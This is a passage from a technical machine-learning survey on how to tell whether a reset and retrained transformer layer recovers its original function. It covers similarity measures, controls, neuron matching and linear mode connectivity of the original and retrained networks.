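*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) resets the MLP in one block of a trained transformer, then fine-tunes the model on three classification datasets (IMDB, AG News and DBPedia) and two language-modeling datasets (EnWik8 and Penn Treebank).

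| Dataset | Original loss | After reset | After fine-tuning | Accuracy at the three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.372 | 0.645 | 0.428 | 87.5%, 68.8%, 87.5% |
| AG News | 0.285 | 0.601 | 0.299 | 90.5%, 76.6%, 90.7% |
| DBPedia | 0.190 | 0.302 | 0.204 | 93.8%, 87.5%, 94.5% |
| EnWik8 | 0.968 | 1.305 | 0.951 | – |
| Penn Treebank | 4.525 | 6.970 | 4.464 | – |

Performance recovered almost everywhere, but all five losses ended slightly above or below the original. Networks with identical outputs have identical losses, so the whole network does not compute exactly the same function as before. If fine-tuning updated only the reset MLP, the change must be in that MLP. Otherwise, it could be in other layers too.

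The same reasoning supports a stronger conclusion when the rest of the model is frozen during retraining. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* reports final perplexities for 13 layers of a small model, each retrained alone after noise was added to it. Six runs ended between 17.6 and 19.8, below the original 22.6, and seven ended between 27.3 and 176. Because everything else was frozen, the retrained layer must have given different outputs from the original on the test sentences in all 13 cases. Retraining lasted at most 200 steps, and a longer run might have brought some of the layers closer to the original.

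Fittschen and colleagues randomly reinitialized the entire first block of a model that had trained on 100 million words of English. They also replaced its vocabulary, embeddings and output layer, then trained the whole model on 30 million more words. They found that, measured by perplexity, this model kept only 30% of the advantage that the English training otherwise gave over a random start. They did not compare the new block with the old one.

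They did test function in models whose blocks they had kept. Their probe is a sequence of 128 random tokens, repeated once. An induction head should attend from each token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence. The average attention to that token is about 0.006 in an untrained model, and a head counts as an induction head if its average is above 0.3. This probe doesn't depend on the head's weights or on the meaning of the text, so it would suit a reset attention layer well.

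*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reset induction heads during training whenever a head's score rose above a threshold. The model relearned this type of function but did not replace the heads one for one, since it formed more induction heads than it would have in a normal run. When the researchers also reset the optimiser's stored values for those heads, training got stuck and the scores of all the heads rose.

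A function can also return in a different layer. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained the language model DistilBERT to label names in text, then zeroed the half of its neurons that responded most specifically to place names. The F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two rounds of retraining. Before the damage, neurons specific to place names were most common in the last layer, at 22% of its neurons. After retraining, they made up 9% of that layer and 20% of the fourth. For a second model, DistilGPT2, the paper gives two conflicting distributions of neurons before the damage, so the DistilBERT result is more reliable.

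Even without retraining, later layers can compensate for a disrupted layer, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) leaves open whether a compensating layer only helps preserve the final prediction or also replaces the missing features. After joint retraining, a comparison should therefore include the reset layer's neighbours.

### Comparing the layer's outputs

Frozen retraining makes the comparison simple. The original layer $h$ and the retrained layer $\tilde h$ receive the same activations $a_i$ and write to the same coordinates, so their outputs can be subtracted directly:

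$$E = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \tilde h(a_i) - h(a_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h(a_i) - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the original layer's average output. $E$ is 0 if the two layers agree on every input tested, and 1 if the retrained layer does no better than always outputting that average.

In a transformer, $h$ should be what the layer adds to the residual stream, not the stream afterwards. Suppose the incoming stream has length 10, and the old and new layers each add a vector of length 1, at right angles to the stream and to each other. The two additions have a cosine similarity of 0, but the resulting streams have a cosine similarity of $100/101$, or about 0.99.

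A small $E$ doesn't guarantee that little has changed, because $E$ gives the most weight to the directions in which outputs vary most. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 8 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's activations held 95% of the variance, yet keeping only those 8 raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. In Mistral 7B, replacing the last block with a linear map that had about a thirty-fifth of the weights raised perplexity by only 1.71, so a much simpler function can be an adequate substitute. $E$ also counts differences in directions that no later layer uses.

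Joint retraining also changes the activations that earlier layers produce. If the original and retrained layers are compared on the same activations, whether old or new, one of them receives inputs it wasn't trained on. In the same study, researchers replaced five Mistral blocks one after another with linear maps, and the share of variance that the maps captured fell from 94% to 60%, partly because each replacement changed the inputs to the next.

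### Comparing the network's predictions

Later layers turn the reset layer's output into a prediction, so a comparison of predictions gives most weight to the differences that matter to them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original network's probabilities $p$ and the retrained network's probabilities $q$, averaged over $N$ inputs:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y p(y\mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x_i)}{q(y\mid x_i)}$$

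$D$ can reveal changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose a network gives three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the retrained network gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The loss is the same whenever the first word is right, but $D$ is 0.04. If the neighbouring layers are frozen, any difference in the predictions must come from the reset layer. However, the reset layer can compute a different function without changing the predictions. In the small network of the first section, the retrained first layer produced different numbers with the same sum, so $D$ is zero.

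A cruder measure is the share of examples on which both networks give the same top answer. This can miss nearly complete damage. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* describes a GPT-2 model trained to complete sentences with random names. For a sentence about John and Mary, the model still ranked "Mary" first, but its score was 21.7 against 21.4 for "Elizabeth", who isn't in the sentence. That makes "Mary" only about 1.35 times as likely as "Elizabeth". The attention heads that normally copy the right name had almost stopped doing so.

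Agreement also depends on accuracy. If two networks have error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, they can disagree on at most $e_A + e_B$ of the examples, so two very accurate networks always agree on nearly every example. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) trained pairs of small image networks on handwritten digits. Each pair started from the same weights, learned two groups of digits in opposite orders, and then received identical training on all ten. After 10,000 steps of this common training, average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%, and the networks disagreed on 2.74% of images. With those error rates they could have disagreed on at most 2.92%, assuming the same test images for both figures, so they were making almost entirely different mistakes.

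### Allowing for different coordinates

After joint retraining, the layer may compute the same features in a rotated or reordered form, so direct subtraction no longer works. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by asking whether two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' outputs, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. Linear CKA is then

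$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either layer's outputs doesn't change it.

CKA ignores the order of a layer's outputs, which makes it too lenient when the neighbouring layers are frozen. If a retrained layer output the right values in the wrong order, CKA would be 1 but the network would fail. CKA also needs many inputs, because with only two it equals 1 for any pair of layers, as long as each layer responds differently to the two inputs.

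Researchers disagree about what a high CKA value means. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) holds that CKA captures functional equivalence. *No Free Swap* tested this by using CKA and a swap test to choose a redundant layer of Qwen3-8B to remove. The swap test exchanges layers and measures the change in the model's predictions. Removing the layer chosen with CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen with the swap test. This experiment compared different layers of one model, and two versions of the same layer might be easier to compare. Still, CKA's standard benchmark is undemanding. As *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes it, a measure passes if it matches layer 5 of one model to layer 5 of another that started from different random weights, which it can do even if the two layers compute different functions.

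Mutlu's pairs of networks had an average CKA of 0.86 across two layers when their accuracies matched. New classifiers trained on the later layer, with 500 labelled images per digit, differed in accuracy by only 0.09 points between the networks in a pair. That layer therefore held much the same information about the digits in both networks, though possibly in a different form. A frozen next layer needs the information in its original form, so the accuracy of a new classifier doesn't show that a retrained layer has recovered its original function.

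Neuron matching looks for a one-to-one correspondence. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, set out the two common versions, which choose the reordering that brings either the weights or the activations of two networks closest together:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\lVert\theta_A - \pi(\theta_B)\rVert^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\pi}\,\sum_{\ell}\lVert H_A^{(\ell)} - P^{(\ell)}H_B^{(\ell)}\rVert_F^2$$

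Here $\pi$ is a reordering of all the neurons, $P^{(\ell)}$ is its part for layer $\ell$, and $H^{(\ell)}$ holds that layer's activations. For a reset MLP with frozen neighbours, only the hidden neurons inside the block need matching. The method always finds some best match, even between unrelated layers, so the remaining distance has to be compared with a chance baseline. The method also fails when two new neurons together compute what one old neuron did, even though the block as a whole may compute exactly what it did before.

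### Swapping and stitching

Another test moves a layer from one network into the other. If the other layers were frozen during retraining, this test adds no information, because the retrained network is already the original network with a new layer in it. If the layers were retrained jointly, the test can show how well the retrained layer works with the original versions of the other layers. In the two-weight network discussed earlier, combining the jointly retrained layer with the other layer's original weight gives an output of 1.10 instead of 1.

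Model stitching allows for such a mismatch by training a simple connecting map $S$, usually linear, between the two networks while everything else stays frozen:

$$f_{\text{stitched}}(x) = g_B\big(S\,h_A(e_A(x))\big)$$

In the example, $S = 0.91$ removes the mismatch completely, so the two layers compute the same function up to scale. In large networks, a successful stitch is weaker evidence. Researchers usually train $S$ to perform the task, so $S$ may learn part of the task itself, and the result is again a task score. Training $S$ to reproduce the old layer's outputs would be a stricter test.

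A failed transplant is also hard to interpret. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), researchers moved single blocks from a model trained on stories into models trained on code, and measured how well each model's activations predicted human brain recordings. Only two of 360 measurements changed significantly, in opposite directions. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that single blocks carry nothing, because a transplanted block receives activations in a coordinate system it wasn't trained on.

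Fittschen and colleagues found the same dependence on other parts of the network. They copied parts of their English model into a random model and trained it. Copying six attention heads (two that attend to the previous token and four induction heads) gave 15% of the full model's advantage, copying the first block gave 14%, and copying both gave 79%. The heads depend on a constant vector that the first block's MLP writes into the residual stream. When they replaced that MLP's output with its average, the main previous-token head and the main induction head both kept working. A retrained first block could therefore make these heads work again by supplying the constant, whatever else it computed.

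### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a language model chooses between two words, one of which is correct. Frozen earlier layers supply two cues, a repetition cue $r$ based on the earlier text and a topic cue $t$ based on the subject. Each cue is 1 if it favours the correct word, −1 if it favours the wrong word, and 0 if it is missing. The layer under test outputs a score $s$, and a frozen final layer gives the correct word a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

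The original layer computes $s = 2r + t$. After a reset, retraining stops as soon as the loss returns to its old value, and the new layer computes $s = r + 2t$. Of 100 ordinary texts, 80 contain both cues, 10 contain only the repetition cue ($r$) and 10 contain only the topic cue ($t$). The new layer is less confident than the old one on the repetition-only texts and more confident on the topic-only texts, so the average loss is identical. As a control, an unreset copy trains for the same time and ends at $s = 2.05r + 1.1t$.

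| Compared with the original (invented numbers) | Unreset copy | Reset copy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (originally 0.083) | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Accuracy (originally 100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Same top answer, ordinary texts | 100% | 100% |
| Divergence $D$ | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
| Output error $E$ | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Same top answer when the cues conflict | 100% | 0% |

The network performs as well as it did before the reset, but the retrained layer has only partly recovered its original function. The layer uses both cues again and gives its old output on 80 of the 100 texts, but the relative importance of the cues has reversed. When repetition and topic point to different words, which never happens in ordinary texts, the original network follows repetition and the retrained one follows topic, so their outputs always differ.

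The loss in this example is convex, and longer training would make the two cues nearly equal in both networks. A real layer with several local minima might never converge in this way, so an experimenter should record the measures throughout retraining, not only when the loss recovers.

### Controls

A test of function, like a test of performance, needs an unreset copy that trains for the same time. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copy a partly trained network, disturb the weights of one copy, train both on the same batches and compare them. Because the batches are identical, any difference comes from the disturbance. A reset experiment could use the same design, with a reset in place of the disturbance. A third copy, also unreset but trained on the data in a different order, would show how much variation to expect without a reset.

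An experiment on GPT-2 small shows why such a control is needed. Researchers trained the model to complete sentences with the wrong name, then repaired it by training it on correct examples. The repaired model regained its original mechanism in a stronger form, which could be mistaken for incomplete recovery. But the strengthening came from training on the task rather than from the damage. When the researchers trained an intact GPT-2 small on correct examples for three epochs, its average margin between the right and wrong name also rose, from 3.55 to 11.56.

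Similarity scores need a reference value too. *Primus* (2025) removed the transformer blocks from nine medical imaging networks, trained the reduced networks and used CKA to compare their internal activations with those of the full versions. It also compared full networks trained with different seeds to establish what counted as a large change. In three of the nine designs, removing the transformer blocks made little or no difference to these activations. For a reset layer, useful reference values would be its similarity to the original just after the reset and the similarity between two unreset copies.

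Resetting the layer several times with different random initial weights separates the effect of those weights from the effect of the surrounding layers, which a single reset can't do. If ten retrained layers all match the original, the data and the frozen neighbours largely determine the function. If they match one another but not the original, the reason may be that the first run used a different learning-rate schedule or stopped early. If the ten differ widely from one another, the initial weights still influence the result.

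The test inputs should include some that training did not cover, such as random repeated tokens or texts whose cues conflict. A layer that matches the original only on familiar text may have learned a different rule that happens to give the same answers there.

### What independently trained networks share

Networks trained from different seeds offer indirect evidence about which functions the data and architecture tend to produce. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compared several training runs of a small two-layer language model. Every run had one head that attends to the current token, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, but their number and positions varied. The induction head was the first head of the second layer in one run and the seventh in another, and a third run had two induction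 heads.

Individual neurons recur less often. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models with different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Larger patterns of activity can also differ. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) plots the activations of one layer in models that differ only in their seed. The plots diverge early in training and stay different, but the axes were fitted separately for each plot, which could account for part of the difference.

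Functions may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also look for shared features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary depends on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. Autoencoders trained separately on the old and new layers would therefore suggest large differences even if the layers were identical, but using one dictionary for both avoids this problem.

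Stitching gives more favourable results. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that they could join the lower part of one image network to the upper part of another, trained from a different seed, with little loss of accuracy. The two networks' features must have been compatible up to a simple map, at least as far as the task required.

Independently trained networks are a harder case than a single reset layer because they share no trained weights, so they can differ in their coordinates and in how the work is divided among their layers. A reset layer receives the original inputs, and if its neighbours are frozen, it has to produce outputs they can already use. Low similarity between seeds therefore doesn't imply that a reset layer would fail to relearn its function. High similarity is encouraging but not conclusive, because a network trained from scratch has to develop an induction head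 somewhere to copy repeated text, while a network with one reset layer may still have working induction heads in other layers.

The models of Fittschen and colleagues fall between these cases. Their induction heads appeared in nearly the same places in every run only when the transformer body came from a model trained on English. These heads had survived from the English training, so the result shows that retained components keep their function while new embeddings adapt to them. If the experimenter resets the attention layer itself, the earlier layers still supply the previous-token information that an induction head needs, but nothing determines which head in the layer should use it. For a fair test, the experimenter would look for the function in every head of the layer and, after joint retraining, in the other layers too.

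## Whether low-loss paths join the original and retrained networks

Two networks are connected if the weights of one can change gradually into the other's without a large rise in loss on the way. An experimenter can test this for the original and retrained networks by measuring the loss along a path, without choosing which internal features to compare. Most of the evidence comes from pairs of networks that started from different random weights, which is a harder case than a network with one reset layer.

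### Curved paths

In 2018, two teams independently found that curved paths of low loss join separately trained image networks. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, searched for the path whose highest point is as low as possible:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p:\,\theta_1\to\theta_2}\;\max_{\theta\in p}\,L(\theta)$$

Their method, which comes from chemistry, starts with a chain of networks spaced evenly along the straight line between the two ends. Each network then moves to lower its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so it can't slide back towards one of the ends. After every round, the method spaces the networks evenly again. It also checks periodically for bumps in the loss between neighbours and inserts extra networks there. Joining one pair took about as much computation as training a network once.

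Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks for each of several designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Along the paths they found between these networks, training loss stayed essentially as low as at the ends, and test error rose slightly. The networks at the ends were clearly different, since no two ResNets shared more than 70% of their mistakes.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a path with a single bend is often enough to connect two trained networks at low loss. Their path runs straight from the first network to a bend $\theta$, then straight to the second. They start $\theta$ at the midpoint between the two networks, then repeatedly pick a random point on the path and change $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss there.

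In the two-weight network with loss $(1-w_1w_2)^2$, the straight line between the solutions $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ reaches a loss of about 0.32. Bending the path so that it runs straight from each solution to $(1, 1)$ lowers the maximum loss to about 0.016.

In large networks, error is much higher on straight paths than on bent ones. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, Garipov and colleagues measured a test error of up to 90% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. For two residual designs, the highest errors on the straight line were 80% and 66%. The bent paths kept the error nearly constant. Different bent paths can also join the same two networks. Two searches between the same VGG-16 networks, which were 50 units apart, ended with bends 29.6 units apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*,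 later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many separately trained networks.

If curved paths join networks that share only their design and data, we should expect one between the original and retrained networks, and we would learn very little about the reset layer from finding it. The function can also change along such a path. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network at one end with those of a network partway along the path. When the second network was at least 40% of the way along, this reduced the error as much as averaging the two ends did, so the predictions had changed substantially while the loss stayed the same.

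### Why straight paths usually fail

A network with two hidden neurons can compute the function $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its incoming and outgoing weights are both $(1, -1)$. Swapping the neurons changes both pairs to $(-1, 1)$ and leaves the function unchanged. But halfway between the two settings, all four weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. On the inputs 1 and −1, the average squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 at the midpoint.

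Curved paths have the same problem in a network this small. The first neuron's incoming weight has to go from 1 to −1, so at some point it is zero and the neuron outputs nothing. The other neuron can respond to positive inputs or to negative ones, but not to both, so the loss at that point is at least 0.5.

A spare third neuron removes the obstacle. Its incoming weight can rise to 1 without changing the network's output as long as its outgoing weight is zero. The outgoing weight of 1 can then move gradually from the first neuron to the third while their combined output stays the same. This frees the first neuron to take over from the second, and the second can then take over from the third. The two original neurons have swapped places along a path that bends several times but keeps the loss at zero. Large networks probably have a lot of spare capacity of this kind. Draxler and colleagues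 cite earlier work in which high barriers between networks with three hidden neurons disappeared as the hidden layer grew.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong on a straight line in general. Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the weights of the same layer in two networks, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the inputs that reach it. If the layer's weights and inputs are both blended in the proportion $\alpha$, the result is

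$$\alpha W_AH_A+(1-\alpha)W_BH_B-\alpha(1-\alpha)(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)$$

The first two terms are the blend of the two layers' outputs, and the last term is an error. The error is zero if the layers have the same weights or receive the same inputs, or if the weight difference times the input difference is zero. Zhou and colleagues found that the error is close to zero in linearly connected image networks, and that ReLU acts almost linearly between such networks, which happens when a neuron's value before clipping has the same sign in both. They proved that if the error is exactly zero and ReLU acts exactly linearly in every layer, the features of the blended network are a blend of the two networks' features. Neither condition holds in the two-neuron example. For the input 1, the two differences multiply to 4, and both neurons change sign between the networks.

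### Matching the neurons first

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that neuron order explains most of these barriers. As *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) puts the conjecture, two networks trained with stochastic gradient descent are probably linearly connected once someone has reordered the neurons of one of them suitably. Ainsworth and colleagues then developed Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding the reordering. The version that Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, adapted for their own work compares only the weights and needs no data. For an ordinary chain of layers, it works as follows:

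1. Keep network A as it is, and start with network B's neurons in their existing order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and score every pairing of a neuron $i$ in A with a neuron $j$ in B by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are: $s_{ij} = \langle w^{\text{in}}_{A,i},\, w^{\text{in}}_{B,j}\rangle + \langle w^{\text{out}}_{A,i},\, w^{\text{out}}_{B,j}\rangle$.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, for which fast exact algorithms exist, and reorder B's neurons to match. Each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, so B's function doesn't change.
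4. Go on to the other layers. Reordering one layer changes the scores in the layers next to it, so repeat the cycle until the pairings stop changing.

In the two-neuron example, A's first neuron has a score of −2 with B's first neuron and 2 with B's second. The algorithm therefore swaps B's neurons, which makes the two networks identical. With several hidden layers, finding the best reordering for all the layers at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm may find one that is good but not the best.

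Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that matching with Git Re-Basin initially removed the barrier only in networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues later extended the result to networks with batch normalisation and networks without normalisation. Width still matters, though. When Kiss and colleagues matched ResNet-20 networks, large barriers remained at both the standard width and double the width. Greater width may help because a neuron is more likely to have a close counterpart in the other network when there are more candidates.

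Another way to test the conjecture is to remove the freedom to reorder neurons. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* describes networks whose neurons are not interchangeable because some of each neuron's weights are fixed. Separately trained networks of this kind were linearly connected without matching their neurons. Freezing the layer after a reset layer has a similar effect.

### Transformers and language models

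Aligning two transformers takes more than reordering their neurons because transformers have more symmetries. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes recent evidence that linear connectivity typically fails in the raw weights but often appears after one accounts for a model's symmetries.

Theus and colleagues started from weight matching and then trained the matching itself. Their method blends the two networks, measures the loss of the blend, and adjusts the transformation of network B to lower that loss. Except in some deliberately approximate variants, the transformations only reorder or rotate internal coordinates and preserve B's function. For small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without matching and 0.36 with weight matching. Training the matching with reorderings alone gave 0.45, and allowing rotations of the residual stream lowered it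 to zero.

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) transformed both networks instead of one and applied the method to published language models. The first row below comes from Theus and colleagues, who trained two small GPT-2-style models. The other rows are Li and Shen's results for Pythia, a family of open models.

| Model | No matching | Weight matching | Best trained matching |
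|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, 6 layers | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Weight matching barely helped the larger Pythia models and slightly raised the barrier for two of them, but trained matching removed most of the barrier. The remaining barriers are small but not negligible. A barrier of 0.23 raises perplexity by about 26%, compared with roughly a hundredfold for a barrier of 4.60.

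Li and Shen report that the barrier was also low for Pythia with 6.9 billion weights but much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size. They suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation may matter as well as scale. They also prove that transforming both models gives no more freedom than transforming one, yet transforming both lowered the barrier for the 160-million-weight Pythia from 0.27 to 0.18. A barrier that remains after matching may therefore mean only that the search missed a better match.

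When Theus and colleagues trained the matching, the order of neurons and heads hardly changed from the one they had found by weight matching. The improvement came mainly from adjusting the rotation of the residual stream. This is encouraging for reset experiments with frozen neighbours, because the frozen layers keep the stream in its original coordinates. Joint retraining could in principle rotate the coordinates, but the other layers all start in the original ones, so training puts little pressure on them to change.

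### Averaging one layer at a time

Adilova and colleagues measured barriers for individual layers, which is closer to a reset experiment. They took two trained networks, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, and replaced one layer of the first with the average of that layer in both. The layer-wise averaging barrier for layer $i$ of $D$ is

$$B_i = L\big(\theta_a^{(1)},\dots,\tfrac12\theta_a^{(i)}+\tfrac12\theta_b^{(i)},\dots,\theta_a^{(D)}\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_a)+L(\theta_b)\big)$$

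Their general definition of a barrier uses the worst blend, but their barrier experiments measured the midpoint average. Inserting the averaged layer into the second network may give a different result if that network is less robust. They attributed differences of around 2% to the randomness of training.

The main experiments used ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. In one setup the two networks started from the same weights but saw the data in a different order, and in another they started from different weights and saw it in the same order. In two more, each network trained on its own part of the data, with either a similar or a different mix of classes. In every setup, averaging the whole networks produced a barrier, but averaging any single layer did not.

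Adilova and colleagues also trained a small GPT-like model with 12 layers on Wikipedia text. Most layers had no barrier, but some early ones did when the models started from different weights and trained at a low learning rate. The last layer had a barrier as large as the whole network's when it shared its weights with the first layer, as it does in many language models, and a much smaller one otherwise.

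The team then compared pairs of published Pythia models that were the same size but trained on different datasets. The output layer had a significant barrier in the smaller pairs, but not in the pair with 410 million weights per model. In the smallest pair, with 70 million weights per model, that barrier reached about 9 on the paper's relative scale, while the barriers for most attention and MLP matrices stayed below 1.

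These exceptions are consistent with the loss being convex in the weights of a final linear layer when all earlier layers are fixed. Convexity only keeps the loss along the path from rising above the straight line between its values at the two ends. One end here is a network whose output layer is taken entirely from the other network, and its loss may be very high. The barrier's definition excludes that loss and compares the loss at the midpoint with the losses of the two intact networks.

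In the two-weight network, for example, replacing the second weight of $(2, 0.5)$ with that of $(0.5, 2)$ gives $(2, 2)$, which has a loss of 9. Using the average of the two second weights instead gives a loss of 2.25, which is below the upper bound of 4.5 from convexity but far above the zero loss of both original networks. Averaging both weights gives a loss of only 0.32, so averaging a single layer can do more harm than averaging the whole network.

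Unlike a borrowed layer, a layer retrained among frozen neighbours has trained with the layers around it. If the first weight stays frozen at 2, retraining brings the second back to 0.5, not to 2. When retraining restores performance, the loss is low at both ends of the line between the original and retrained layers. Where the loss is convex along that line, there can be no barrier, so these layers should be better connected than the ones Adilova and colleagues averaged.

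A barrier can also be absent because the layer is robust to changes in its weights. In ResNet-18, random changes to a layer's weights did little harm when they were as large as the change made by averaging. Replacing the layer entirely with the other network's layer did raise the loss, particularly in the layers that Zhang, Bengio and Singer had found to be critical when reset. Layers that tolerate being reset may therefore tolerate being averaged with almost anything. An experimenter can check for this by also measuring the loss along the line from the original layer to the reset layer before retraining. If there is no barrier on that line either, the absence of a barrier after retraining is not evidence of relearning.

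Adilova and colleagues found barriers when they averaged several layers together. They added layers to the averaged group one by one, in one run from the input upwards and in another from the output downwards. Large groups near either end caused no barrier, but one arose once the group reached the middle layers. Sliding groups of four, five and seven layers gave the same result, as did tests on VGG-11. With a low learning rate and different starting weights, early layers also caused barriers. The team left the reason open. The error term given earlier offers a partial explanation, since it arises only when a layer's weights and its inputs both differ. Averaging neighbouring layers produces both differences, but this doesn't explain why the barrier depends on the middle layers.

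### What to expect after a reset

If an experimenter resets a single weight matrix and retrains it with everything else frozen, the matrix receives the same inputs in the original and retrained networks, and all later layers have the same weights. The error term is therefore zero in every layer of a plain network, and only a nonlinearity can create a barrier. If the reset matrix is the last layer, the only later nonlinearity is the usual convex loss, so two well-trained versions are always linearly connected.

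In earlier layers, ReLU can still cause a barrier when neurons change sign, as when two neurons swap in the first section's absolute-value network. That example relied on equal weights in the second layer, which trained layers rarely have, so such barriers should be less common in real networks.

Resetting a whole MLP or attention layer gives retraining more freedom. The two-neuron network is a small MLP, for example, and retraining it from random weights could easily swap its neurons. An experimenter should therefore match the neurons or heads inside the reset layer before measuring the barrier, as Tran and colleagues did with the attention layers they retrained.

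Joint retraining can end at very different weights, as the two-weight network shows. Three of the solutions below compute exactly the same function as $(2, 0.5)$, but the loss halfway between $(2, 0.5)$ and each of them varies greatly.

| Second solution | How it arises | Loss halfway from (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.82, 0.55) | Joint retraining after a reset to −1 | 0.000005 |
| (0.5, 2) | Swapping the two weights | 0.32 |
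| (−0.44, −2.28) | Joint retraining after a reset to −3 | 2.87 |

The two retrained solutions differ only in the random value of one weight after the reset. Matching would remove all the barriers in this table, because rescaling turns each solution into any other.

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, estimate the height of a barrier from the distance between two solutions and the curvature of the loss at each. If the curvature is similar at both, the estimate for the midpoint is

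$$B \approx \tfrac18\,(\theta_2-\theta_1)^\top \nabla^2 L(\theta_1)\,(\theta_2-\theta_1)$$

where $\nabla^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For the swapped pair, this gives 1.27 instead of 0.32. It is four times too high for the close pair as well, so it ranks the two correctly. In a ResNet-18, a layer-wise version of the estimate closely matched the measured barriers, and Singh and colleagues needed both the distance and the curvature to get this match. A reset layer that ends up far from its original weights can therefore still be connected to them if the loss is flat in that direction.

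The optimiser can create a barrier too. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights with different data order and augmentation. In eight-layer linear networks, the barrier in test error was 0.06 percentage points with stochastic gradient descent and 74 with Adam. Raising Adam's learning rate gradually at the start of training greatly reduced the barrier in a small ReLU network. Greater depth, harder datasets and reusing the same weights at different positions, as convolutions do, tended to raise barriers.

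If a loss barrier separates the original network from one that was reset and retrained with Adam, the retraining may have caused the barrier, not the reset. Training a control copy in the same way without resetting it would help distinguish the two causes.

### Connectivity and shared mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues conjectured in 2023, as Adilova and colleagues describe it, that a straight low-loss path can join two networks only if they respond similarly to the same meaningful features of the input. A network that recognises cows by their shape, for example, should not be linearly connected to one that relies on the grass around them. If this were right, there would be a loss barrier on the straight path between the original and retrained networks whenever the reset layer had restored performance through a different mechanism.

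Some evidence supports this. In Juneja and colleagues' study, the BERT copies that relied on syntax and those that relied on shared words formed separate groups, with low barriers within each group and high ones between them. Zhou and colleagues found that whenever two image networks were linearly connected, the blended network's features were close to a blend of the two networks' features in nearly every layer. But the two networks' features still differed noticeably, so networks can be related in this way without computing the same thing.

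Other results count against the conjecture. Adilova and colleagues cite Yunis and colleagues, who found low-loss regions in which every blend of several networks performed well even though the networks were not functionally similar. They add that Frankle and colleagues found no simple correlation between linear connectivity and functional similarity.

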